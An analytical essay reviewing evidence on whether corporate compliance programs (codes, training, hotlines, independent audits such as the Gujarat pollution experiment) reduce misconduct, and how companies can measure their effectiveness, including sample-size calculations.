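Employees see misconduct that never reaches a regulator, so surveying them avoids some of the gaps in official records. In a survey of 5,065 employees of US companies, those whose employers had an ethics program saw unethical behavior less often than those whose employers had none. The more components a program had, out of nine studied, the less unethical behavior employees saw.

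Of the program components, accountability policies, which make people answer for their conduct, had the strongest link to less unethical behavior. Codes, training and communication, monitoring and auditing, and policies for investigating and correcting misconduct also had direct links. Ethics officers, reporting lines and incentive policies were linked indirectly, through other components. Screening people before hiring them had no link, although the Guidelines' seven requirements include something similar.

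The survey analysis also produced a recommended order for introducing the components:

1. A code of ethics.
2. Training and communication.
3. Accountability policies.
4. Monitoring and auditing.
5. Policies for investigating and correcting misconduct.
6. An ethics officer or office.
7. A reporting line.
8. Incentive policies.

Apart from screening, US organizations tend to adopt the components in much the same order already. The order makes practical sense, because a company needs to write rules before it trains people in them, and to tell people the rules before it enforces them. But the evidence about timing is weak, because it comes from a survey taken at one point, which did not follow companies as they added components. Companies that had reached the later steps may also have been larger, richer or better run.

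Results are also harder to interpret when the same person describes both the program and the misconduct. Someone who likes and trusts an employer may credit it with more policies than it has and overlook more wrongdoing, and someone with a grievance may do the reverse. These biases would make programs appear linked to good behavior even if they weren't. On the other hand, training should teach employees to recognize misconduct, so those at companies with good programs might report more of it. Much of what employees consider unethical is legal, so the results don't necessarily apply to crime.

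Managers know more about the program but have more reason to present it well. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission has encouraged businesses to adopt compliance programs since 1991, and has forced some to do so. Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of the largest Australian businesses by mail between mid-2004 and mid-2005 to learn how far they had put such programs into practice. In a related article, *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen argue that anonymous and confidential answers can help measure how businesses view the commission and how these views affect their compliance efforts.

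The survey is much larger than most of its kind and suits that purpose well, but it is less suited to showing whether the businesses broke the law less. Anonymity helps managers be frank, but it also makes their answers hard to check against the regulator's files. A manager can describe a training course accurately and still be unaware of a cartel in the sales department, and a business whose program works well may know of more violations than one whose program works poorly.

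Who chooses to answer a survey can severely bias its results. For *Compliance Programs for the Prevention of Economic Crimes* (Sieber and Engelhart 2014), the consultancy Deloitte twice sent questionnaires to more than 5,000 of its clients in Germany. It received 140 and 148 answers from senior business people, less than 3 percent of the number contacted each time. The respondents described their companies' compliance measures and evaluated how effective they were. Companies that are proud of their programs have more reason to reply than companies under investigation, so selection occurs both when a company adopts a program and when it decides whether to talk about it. Such surveys are still useful for learning what measures companies use and why they say they adopted them.

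### Which companies keep their promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, asked when a company's commitment to regulate itself leads to better compliance, rather than whether programs work on average. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They looked at both compliance practices and outcomes, so a facility that made a promise and changed nothing would not count as a success.

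In the research that Ruvinsky describes in the magazine article *Virtue or Else*, facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Ruvinsky explains that surveillance by regulators did more than threats of punishment to make companies follow through. Short added that activists can also watch companies, because companies care about being visible.

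These findings qualify the theory that companies adopt empty programs whenever the law rewards them. Some facilities did what they had promised, and they were more likely to do so when outsiders could notice. But self-regulation worked least well for the facilities that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel call this a substantial limitation on using it to reform struggling organizations. They conclude that self-regulation can make use of companies' own sense of obligation but cannot replace deterrence-based enforcement.

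One weakness is that regulators do not choose at random which facilities to watch. They might concentrate on large ones, for example, which can also afford better environmental staff. Size would then explain some of the improvement that seems to come from surveillance. But more surveillance should also uncover more violations, which would tend to make closely watched facilities look worse. They looked better anyway, which makes the finding more credible.

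The wider literature on compliance systems, whistleblower protection and independent monitors inside companies also suggests that these measures are most likely to work where they are least needed, in companies whose leaders already want to comply, whose employees already expect compliance and whose regulators already supervise them effectively. A program in such a company helps people do what they already intend to do, but where executives profit from violations, it has to work against the people who control its budget.

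This pattern weakens the case for imposing programs on companies that have been in serious trouble, which is a common use of them. A prosecutor who requires a program when settling with such a company is using it where it is least likely to work. The company may still improve if its leaders leave or an outsider starts checking its conduct, but then the program is only part of the reason.

### What the reviews can establish

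Coglianese and Nash (2021), in *Compliance Management Systems*, reviewed studies of systems that make compliance routine. A company with such a system identifies the rules that apply to it, assigns someone to meet each one, tracks progress and corrects failures. The studies cover fields such as environmental protection, workplace safety, finance, health care and aviation. Coglianese and Nash also considered studies of ethics codes and broader systems for managing risk.

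"Compliance Management Systems: Do They Make a Difference?" concludes that firms with certain types of compliance management systems have fewer violations and manage risk better, but that the effects appear "rather modest". Compliance in a large organization also depends on managers' attitudes, culture and information technology, which a checklist does not supply.

This is the most favorable overall judgment among the reviews, but it applies to certain types of systems, which are more specific than the general programs that the Sentencing Guidelines describe. Factories often miss permit deadlines by oversight, and a list of permits and deadlines can help prevent that. A list is less likely to stop a manager who has decided to pay a bribe. Firms with systems may also have been more careful already, which would make the benefit look larger than it is, while better detection of violations would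 make it look smaller. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the true effect could be smaller or greater than the modest one that the studies show.

Coglianese and Nash also discuss whether regulators should require these systems, as some already do. Evidence from firms that adopted a system by choice does not settle whether they should. If a system helps mainly because managers want it to, requiring reluctant firms to adopt one will prevent few violations.

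*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) covers only what governments do, such as passing laws, inspecting companies and punishing them. Writers sometimes look to it for a verdict on compliance programs, but it doesn't give one. It is a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes such reviews on social policy. An earlier phase of the project had collected studies of every kind of intervention, including ethics training and internal programs. Simpson and colleagues found 265 eligible studies for the published review, while the abstract in the US Justice Department's library refers to a summary of 106.

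The results were weak even for these official measures. Simpson and colleagues divided the evidence into 40 possible categories, based on the type of intervention, whether the study looked at individuals, companies or places, and whether it followed them over time, and could calculate an average effect for 19. Most of the averages pointed toward less crime but were not statistically significant, and some pointed toward more. New laws modestly deterred companies, but only in studies that did not follow the companies over time. Regulatory policies such as inspections had a fairly consistent effect on individuals and a mixed one on companies. According to the abstract, combining several interventions had a small but consistent effect on both.

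The review suggests that evidence is thin across the whole field of corporate crime, so the weak record of programs does not show that fines or inspections work better. It also found that studies without control variables were more likely to show an effect than studies with them, and that nonexperimental studies were more likely to show one than experiments. If research on programs follows the same pattern, as selection gives reason to expect, simple comparisons that favor programs are weaker evidence than they appear.

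Simpson and colleagues also explain why better data are missing. For street crime, US researchers can compare police statistics with a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims, and so estimate how much crime the police never hear about. Corporate crime has no equivalent of either source. Many victims of price-fixing or pollution do not know that anyone has harmed them, so even a large survey would miss much corporate crime. Without such an estimate, researchers cannot replace the 10 and 30 percent detection rates in the earlier example with figures for a real company.

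### No evidence of an effect, or evidence of no effect

Krawiec argues that there is too little evidence to conclude that compliance programs deter misconduct, which was a fair description of the research in 2003. In the summary of her article, she also makes the stronger claim that a growing body of evidence indicates that they do not. Supporting that claim requires studies that would have found an effect if there had been one.

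Small studies would often fail to detect a real reduction in violations. Suppose a researcher compares 40 companies that have programs with 40 that do not, the same total as in McKendall and Wagner's study, and that programs reduce violations by 20 percent, from an average of 2.0 a year to 1.6. Violations at each company vary by chance, so the averages of groups this small vary too. Even if the researcher observed exactly the true difference of 0.4, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be about 0.6 either way, so the study could not rule out that programs have no effect.

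The result would then be compatible with programs halving violations and with programs increasing them by 9 percent, so the researcher would have to report no statistically significant effect. Under simple assumptions about chance, a study of this size would detect the real 20 percent reduction only about one time in four. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 350 companies, or more if a few companies commit most of the violations.

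Mathews's sample of 485 corporations was larger, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the result. But a larger sample does not correct for selection or detection, so the comparison may still be misleading. The corporations' codes also predated the Guidelines. The OSHA study covered nearly all of the recommended elements and relied on outside inspectors, which makes it the best evidence in this group that programs of the recommended kind do not greatly reduce violations, at least in workplace safety. It does not show whether such programs reduce violations slightly, or whether they work better against offenses such as fraud or bribery, which inspectors cannot see by walking through a factory.

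How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. A court that cuts a company's fine by 60 percent for having a program is relying on the program to work, but so far there is little reason to assume that a program with the recommended parts will. Nobody has produced evidence that programs do nothing either, which a company would need to justify closing its hotline to save money.

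## What codes, training, hotlines and audits do to behavior

Researchers can test one part of a compliance program more convincingly than a whole program, because a part is easier to assign at random. A company is unlikely to run a full program for a random half of its staff, but it can send the two halves different versions of a policy, and a regulator can change how auditors are chosen at a random half of factories. Random assignment removes the selection effect, because only chance decides who gets the new measure. Few studies of program parts use random assignment, and the results of those that do vary widely.

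The parts of a compliance program also work through different people. Codes and training are aimed at employees who might break a rule, hotline reports go to managers, and audit findings can reach people outside the company. If managers want the misconduct, or tolerate it because it is profitable, telling them about it may change little.

### Codes and policies

Mark Schwartz (2001) interviewed 57 employees, managers and ethics officers at four large Canadian companies and concluded that codes of conduct can influence behavior in several ways. A code can tell employees about a rule they didn't know, warn them of the penalty for breaking it, prompt them to check their own conduct, or give them something to point to when a manager asks for something improper. His metaphors for these effects include a rule book, a mirror and a shield. Interviews can suggest how a code might work, but not how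 often it does, because people may misremember or flatter themselves and nobody knows what they would have done without the code.

Many companies have been moving to shorter policies on the theory that employees will understand and follow what they can read quickly. In *Is Less More?*, Köbis, Oded and colleagues (2025) tested long and short policies with 1,235 employees of an international technology company. They randomly assigned employees to a traditional 19-page policy in standard legal language, a short summary, an infographic or a control group. The company was introducing an anti-corruption policy for the first time, according to Radical Compliance's *Study*, a trade account of the experiment.

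None of the three formats improved employees' knowledge of the rules or reduced corrupt behavior compared with the control group, and the formats' results did not differ from one another. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 300 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points but would probably have found a large one. It also ran online, so it is less certain how these employees would behave with a real contract at stake.

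Köbis and colleagues did find robust evidence that when the risk of corruption is high, employees base their actions on what they consider normal in the company. This would explain why the policies did so little, since a new document doesn't change what an employee has seen colleagues do. But the researchers randomized only the policies, so the perceived norms may not have caused the behavior. An employee who is already willing to pay a bribe may excuse it by believing that everyone else does the same.

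A written policy has uses that this experiment didn't test. For example, a company will find it hard to discipline someone for breaking a rule it never wrote down. The result mainly weakens a company's claim that it prevented misconduct by distributing a policy.

### Signing at the top of the form

A prompt is a small reminder placed where an employee makes a decision. Prompts cost almost nothing, so one that worked would be easy to add to any program. The best-known example moves the signature line on a form to the top. People usually sign at the bottom, after they have filled in any false figures. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people who signed at the top, before filling in the form, made fewer dishonest statements.

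Compliance advice soon included the result. *The Trouble With Corporate Compliance Programs*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that offers companies practical, inexpensive steps based on behavioral research, cites it twice. A company could have applied the result to expense claims, conflict-of-interest declarations or sales reports in an afternoon.

In 2020 the five researchers and two colleagues reported that new experiments had failed to reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after other researchers presented evidence that someone had fabricated the data in its field experiment on the mileage that customers reported to a car insurer. Companies that moved the signature line probably did no harm, but they have no good reason to count the change as a control. The original claim also concerned only people filling in their own forms, and had little to do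 with schemes that several employees run together.

### Training

Training is supposed to do what a policy does while getting more of the employee's attention. The most favorable evidence comes from an exam that US investment advisers take to qualify. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) studied a 2010 change to this exam, the Series 66. Until then, 80 percent of its questions covered rules and ethics and 20 percent covered technical material, as the researchers explain in Word&Way's *Study Finds Ethics Can Be Taught*. The new version gave the two subjects equal weight. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers at US broker-dealers between 2007 and 2017.

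Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which had more ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. For example, if 8 in every 1,000 advisers with the newer exam committed misconduct in a given year, only 6 in every 1,000 with the older one would. This is a large effect for a difference in exam questions, particularly since both groups had studied some ethics.

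The comparison rules out the possibility that advisers who passed the older exam simply worked for more careful firms. It is still weaker than a randomized trial, because they had also qualified earlier, and experience or the market they started in could affect their conduct. The researchers concluded that the result was not fully explained by the exam attracting different people or teaching more rules. The exam seemed to change what advisers regarded as acceptable. Sutherland suggested in MIT Sloan's announcement that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct.

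According to Insurance Journal's *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2019), advisers with no earlier misconduct responded most to the ethics content, while those who had already committed misconduct or had spent several years in the industry responded least or not at all. Most corporate training goes to people already in their jobs, often as an annual refresher. Advisers also have to study for and pass the exam to qualify, whereas employees can often let a compliance video play in the background. According to Soltes, most companies still judge their training by how many employees complete it.

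Park (2020), in *Does Compliance Training Decrease Corporate Misconduct?*, a Harvard Business School doctoral dissertation, compared training records with allegations of misconduct at one large multinational. In-person training affected employees' behavior for only two months, and Park found no evidence that video training had any effect. Economic factors also limited how well the training worked.

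This pattern suggests that training reminds employees of the rules for a while rather than teaching them something lasting. On these figures, training salespeople every January would have little effect by April, long before December, when a company might close most of its deals. Park's results come from a single company, though, and managers there presumably chose who received which kind of training. The detection effect could also hide part of any improvement, because Park measured misconduct by allegations.

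#### Harassment and diversity training

The effect of training can depend on whether it treats trainees as potential offenders or as people who can help stop misconduct. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev (2019) studied harassment programs at 805 US companies over 32 years. They couldn't count harassment, so they used the number of women in management, reasoning that women often leave after being harassed and an effective program should help keep them. The number rose after companies introduced training for managers, which teaches them to notice trouble and step in. It fell after companies introduced training for all employees, which tends to list forbidden acts and treat the men present as potential offenders.

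The number of women managers also fell after companies introduced formal grievance procedures. Dobbin and Kalev attribute this partly to retaliation against women who used the procedures. US courts have accepted these procedures as part of an employer's defense against harassment claims. The study followed the same companies over time, which reduces the selection effect, but its measure is indirect because women leave management for many reasons.

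Diversity training is the clearest example of how a course can change what people think without changing what they do. Krawiec cites an estimate that US companies were spending $200–300 million a year on it around 2001, with "mixed results or even failure". Edward Chang and colleagues (2019) tested a short online course in a randomized experiment with about 3,000 employees of a global organization. The course improved attitudes but not behavior among employees who were initially less supportive of women. It changed some behavior only in groups that were already strongly supportive. A company that surveyed attitudes afterward would have judged the course a success with the less supportive employees, even though their behavior hadn't changed.

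### Hotlines

A hotline is meant to alert someone who can stop misconduct, and it may also deter employees who know they could be reported. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners showing that organizations detect nearly 40 percent of fraud cases through tips. Frauds detected through tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. However, not every tip comes through a hotline, and the frauds found by law enforcement may have been better hidden.

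#### Do companies answer?

Soltes tested hotlines by sending nearly 250 companies four inquiries each, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. His earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), explains the design. He drew the companies at random from 685 large and mid-sized US firms and asked experienced compliance officers to help make the messages realistic. They mainly objected that the first versions were too precise and tidy to pass for real reports. He sent the messages in random order over two months, through web forms or email.

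Each message asked for guidance about conduct that was about to happen or might continue. Companies rarely tell the person who reports past misconduct what they did about it, but they can answer a request for advice. Soltes gave the companies two weeks to reply and did not count automatic acknowledgments. One company apologized for a problem with its mailbox and answered the bribery question after three weeks, which would have been too late for an employee who had to decide.

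One-fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that returned messages or a link to the wrong website. A caller who met one of these might still have got through by another channel, but some channels didn't work at all. About 90 percent of companies replied in time, and in the draft Soltes concluded that claims that companies routinely ignore reports were overstated.

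The hotlines seem to have worked worst in some of the companies that most needed them. Thirteen percent of companies discouraged anonymous reports, often mildly, by saying that callers could withhold their names but should preferably give them. These companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations and characteristics that predict weak internal controls. Companies with such characteristics were also more likely to answer the bribery question by saying it was fine to go ahead, without asking for details. However, Soltes found that a company's characteristics explained relatively little about how it responded overall.

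The test probably makes hotlines look better than they are in the average listed company, because large companies are more likely to have dedicated compliance staff. It also ended at the first reply, so it didn't show whether companies go on to investigate. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at ADT, a security systems company, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014 nobody had investigated them adequately. In one case, more than seven calls over two years concerned the same scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

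Checking whether a hotline accepts and answers a message takes little effort, but Soltes points out that auditors don't normally do it and regulators historically haven't either. He suggests that the FBI could call a company's hotline before prosecutors decide on charges.

#### Do more reports mean fewer problems later?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using records from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of whistleblowing systems. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, but accounting complaints made up only 0.7 percent of the reports. Almost 55 percent concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 15.7 percent concerned business integrity, which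 includes bribery, conflicts of interest and false records.

Companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. Stubben and Welch gave the size of this link in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of an earlier draft. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting systems, roughly the gap between a typical company and one more active than five-sixths of the others.

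| Outcome for the more active company | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending major lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that the number of reports reflects employees' willingness to speak up more than the amount of misconduct. If it mainly reflected misconduct, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. This is another instance of the detection effect, with companies detecting problems internally before they lead to external trouble.

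But the study can't show that the reports caused the improvement. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable, and in a subsample of large and mid-sized companies, those with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. Stubben and Welch controlled for related differences, but some selection effect may remain. All the companies had a system, so the study compares busy hotlines with quiet ones and can't show the effect of having a hotline at all.

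Lawsuits are also only a partial measure of misconduct. A manager who hears about harassment early might stop it, or might settle with the victim and prepare the company's defense. Either would reduce lawsuits, but only stopping the harassment would make the workplace safer. The manager could also bury the complaint, but frustrated employees would then probably turn to outside authorities, and the earlier draft found no link between internal reports and reports to regulators.

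How severely an organization punishes offenders probably matters as well. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which the organization punished misconduct mildly and hesitantly, as its authors say most organizations do. Such a system could backfire if, for example, employees learn from it that a colleague can be reported and receive almost no punishment.

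### Audits in Gujarat

Auditors check what a company says about itself, but the company usually chooses and pays them, so they may lose a client by reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on the effects of changing this arrangement. The experiment covered 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, in the Indian state of Gujarat.

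Since 1996 such plants had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The system's formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

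Everyone involved nevertheless told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator believed the reports were useless, so it gave them little more than a formal review.

#### What the experiment changed

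The researchers assigned about half of the plants at random to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
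- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the engineers.

To set the accuracy bonus, the researchers subtracted the engineers' reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings, which put all the pollutants on one scale. If an auditor reported 200 where the engineers found 250, and the standard deviation was 100, the score was −0.5. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. A final score of zero meant perfect agreement. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average payment stayed at 45,000.

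#### What the auditors and the plants did

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that in 29 percent of the audits there, the auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

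Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to file such a false report. The rate fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems. The same firms reported more truthfully when they had no client to please and someone might check their work, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

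The higher fee alone can't explain this. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average fee rose by 21,000. An auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing figures would have earned more per plant than one who measured properly, at least in the first year, when accuracy didn't affect pay. Auditors may have feared losing future work or their certificates if the repeat visits exposed them.

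About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction took place at the worst plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

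#### How far the result reaches

This is the strongest study of any part of a compliance program because it combines random assignment with outside measurement and tracks the effect on both auditors' reports and pollution. But it tested all the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment of auditors, the central fund, the repeat readings or the bonus. Duflo and colleagues have some nonexperimental evidence that the bonus helped on its own, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who wants the same client next year still benefits from a reputation for leniency even if someone occasionally checks the work, and a plant can undermine a higher official fee with a secret payment.

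The new system left other gaps. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and turn them off afterward. About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in either year, about the same as under the old system, although some of these had closed or were exempt. The trial also covered only small and medium-sized plants in two regions. Their regulator frequently punished violations when it had evidence of them, and more truthful audits might achieve little where nobody acts on them.

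### When managers want the misconduct

The evidence on codes, training, hotlines and audits varies so much in quality that ranking them by effect size would mislead. It is more useful to ask what each result would mean in a company whose managers profit from breaking the rules.

| Part | Best evidence on conduct | Effect | If managers want the misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Randomized, 1,235 employees | None found | No test, but norms set by managers would work against it |
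| Ethics content in a qualifying exam | Comparison around a change of exam | One-fourth less misconduct | Advisers tend to leave; no evidence that the company changes |
| Company training | Records of one multinational | Two months in person, none found for video | Economic factors weaken it |
| Hotline | Correlation across more than 1,000 companies | Fewer fines and lawsuits where employees report more | Depends on who receives the report |
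| Audit with an independent auditor and repeat readings | Randomized, 473 plants | 80% fewer false reports and less pollution | Worked where a regulator could punish |
| Signature at the top | Retracted | None established | No evidence |

There is causal evidence of a sort for training, but training acts on individuals, who can do little on their own about conduct they disapprove of at their employer. Kowaleski and colleagues found that advisers who had passed the version of the exam with more ethics content were more likely to leave employers hit by scandal, and that such departures predicted further scandals. Leaving protects the adviser, but it could make the firm worse if the people who stay are those who mind the misconduct least.

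A hotline has the same difficulty at a higher level, because the people who receive the reports may not act on them. Soltes recounts that officers at the bank Wells Fargo received numerous reports of employees opening fraudulent customer accounts and took no steps to stop it. Employees had recognized the misconduct and their reports got through, so better training or a better phone line would not have fixed the problem. Sending reports directly to the board might have helped if the directors wanted to know about the misconduct.

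The Gujarat plants are the only case here in which a measure demonstrably reduced conduct that was profitable for the company. Treating waste costs money, and the people who ran the plants knew what they were releasing. They changed because the information went to a regulator and they could no longer choose who produced it. This supports outside audits with those features, but it provides little evidence about the audits most companies have, where the auditor is an employee or a firm that hopes to be hired again.

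It also worked on something that a second team could measure again within weeks, which isn't possible with a bribe or a price-fixing call. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, proposed by Rahman in 2012, in which whoever pays for the monitoring secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. This was unnecessary in Gujarat because pollution varies enough by itself that an auditor couldn't reliably guess the level without measuring it.

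## How to measure whether a program works

A covert test like the one Rahman proposed is one of the more convincing ways to check a compliance program, but companies seldom run one. In a survey of compliance officers that Soltes cites, only 70 percent of companies tried to measure the effect of their programs, and only half of those, or about a third of all the companies, were reasonably confident that they were measuring it properly.

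A company can track dozens of compliance measures without learning whether its employees break the law less. In January 2017 the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services held a meeting to develop better measures for health-care organizations, and the resulting guide listed 582. Soltes complains that the guide gave companies no way to tell which ones are relevant to effectiveness.

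### Five common errors

Soltes describes five errors that make a weak program look effective. He presents each as a reasonable-sounding answer that a company might give to a question in the Evaluation guidance.

The number of employees a company punished doesn't show whether it disciplines people consistently. A company that punished nine employees last year may have punished everyone who broke its rules. But if fifty people broke them, it let 41 off, and the nine may have been the most junior employees, who brought in the least revenue. To show prosecutors that its discipline is consistent, the company also needs to account for the cases in which it did nothing.

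Other measures are invalid, meaning they have no causal link to what the program is supposed to achieve. One example is training completion rates, which Soltes compares to judging teachers by how many exam papers their students hand in. Total spending has the same defect, because a larger budget may pay for better monitoring or for window dressing, and a smaller one may reflect neglect or efficiency.

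Some measures, such as the number of speeches in which leaders praise integrity, can be judged only with hindsight. Goldman Sachs had long told the public that it followed the letter and spirit of the law, so anyone counting such statements would have rated its leaders highly. In 2010 the bank paid a $550 million penalty over its marketing of a mortgage investment, and a shareholder sued, claiming that its statements about integrity had misled investors. Goldman asked the court to dismiss the case, calling most of those statements "puffery". A company can mean what it says and still argue that its words were too vague to sue over, so Soltes goes too far when he treats this defense as an admission that the bank was never committed to them. But he is right that nobody could have learned from the speeches how the bank would behave when acting with integrity would cost it money. He would look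 instead at executives' private messages to each other.

The fourth error is to treat a legal record as evidence of behavior. Companies routinely have employees sign a statement that they have read and understood a policy. The signature helps if the company later wants to fire someone for breaking the policy, but the employee may have signed without reading the policy, and colleagues may have made clear that nobody is expected to follow it.

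Survey results depend on who answers and how honestly. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 800 have never seen a violation, and 90 percent of them say they would report one. The other 200 have seen one, and only 30 percent of them would report it. If half of the first group answer the survey but only a tenth of the second, 87 percent of respondents will say they would report a violation. The company will conclude that its employees speak up, although most of those who have seen a violation would not report it.

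Companies often interpret such figures by comparing them with those of other companies. One large hotline provider publishes the typical number of reports per 100 employees for this purpose. A company below the median may have less misconduct, or its employees may be more afraid to report it. It may also differ from the others in size, industry and risk. Soltes therefore rejects benchmarking and proposes that each company test its own measures against its own data.

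### Hotlines

Soltes would interpret the number of hotline calls with a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors constant. The company would adjust the number of calls in each period for how many people could have called, where it operates, how it is performing and how easy the hotline is to use. If calls are still unusually high in some period, he attributes the excess to more allegations of misconduct, which would mean that the hotline is working.

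The weakness of this design is that the excess also includes the effects of anything the company failed to adjust for. If a harassment scandal elsewhere is in the news for a month, employees may come forward with old incidents, and the model would count those reports as unusually high misconduct that month.

Test reports avoid this difficulty because whoever sends them knows how many there were and what was in them. Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, suggest that compliance offices occasionally file sample complaints and track the responses. A company could do this in four steps:

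1. Write realistic reports about its main risks, and decide in advance what a good response to each would be.
2. Have someone outside the compliance office send them at random times through every channel, with only a director and a lawyer aware of the test.
3. Record whether each report arrives, who receives it, whether anyone investigates, and how long each stage takes.
4. Reveal the test before anyone disciplines an employee because of it.

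Soltes's field test of hotlines ended at the first reply because he was an outsider, but a company can follow its own test reports through the whole investigation. If it sends 40 and staff investigate 30 of them properly, the success rate is 75 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That is enough to distinguish a hotline that works from one that nobody answers, although the test can't measure whether employees with real complaints would dare to use the hotline.

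### Training in stages

Soltes separates whether training improves employees' understanding of the rules from whether it changes their behavior. To measure understanding, he would test employees before and after the course, drawing both sets of questions at random from the same bank so that the later test isn't easier. A test on the day of the course mostly measures short-term memory, so he recommends another one weeks or months later.

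To measure the effect of training on behavior, he proposes a regression that compares violations by trained and untrained employees, adjusting for their position, age, gender, past conduct and how often people in their group report problems. To avoid a selection effect, the company can introduce the training in stages, as Garrett and Mitchell suggest for any change to a program, and choose at random who is trained first.

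A company with 200 offices might pick 100 at random for a new anti-bribery course this year and train the rest next year. In the meantime, auditors who don't know which offices have had the course examine the same share of each office's payments. The company then compares all employees in the first 100 offices with all employees in the others, including those who skipped the course, because they may be the most likely to break the rules. Audit findings are a better measure than hotline reports, which are more affected by the detection effect.

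Even a careful comparison can give the wrong answer if the course teaches people how to avoid getting caught. For example, a company that taught its salespeople which words to keep out of their emails would probably find fewer violations in those emails. Soltes assumes in his model that the course doesn't teach concealment, but he mentions in a footnote that Intel's compliance program had a reputation as best practice until the New York Attorney General said its actual effect was "to school Intel executives in cover-up, rather than compliance".

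### How many employees a trial needs

Serious misconduct is uncommon, so a trial needs many people. Suppose 1 percent of employees commit misconduct in a normal year, and the company wants to know whether training cuts that to 0.5 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect when there is none (the 5 percent level), and it wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80 percent power). The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

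n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two misconduct rates. The sum in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.004975, or 0.014875. Dividing by 0.005² gives 595, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 4,700 employees in each group, or 9,400 in all. The company would expect about 47 offenders in the untrained group and 23 in the trained one.

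That calculation assumes a large effect and perfect detection. Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

| What the company compares | Rate without training | Rate with training | Employees needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, if training halves it | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Misconduct, if training cuts it by a fifth | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Recorded misconduct, if training halves it and the company finds one case in ten | 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
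| Failures in a staged test of conduct | 30% | 20% | 290 |

The required sample sizes rise further if the company assigns whole offices to training, because people who share a manager tend to behave alike. If each office has 50 people whose behavior is only slightly correlated (0.01), the 4,700 in the first row becomes about 7,000.

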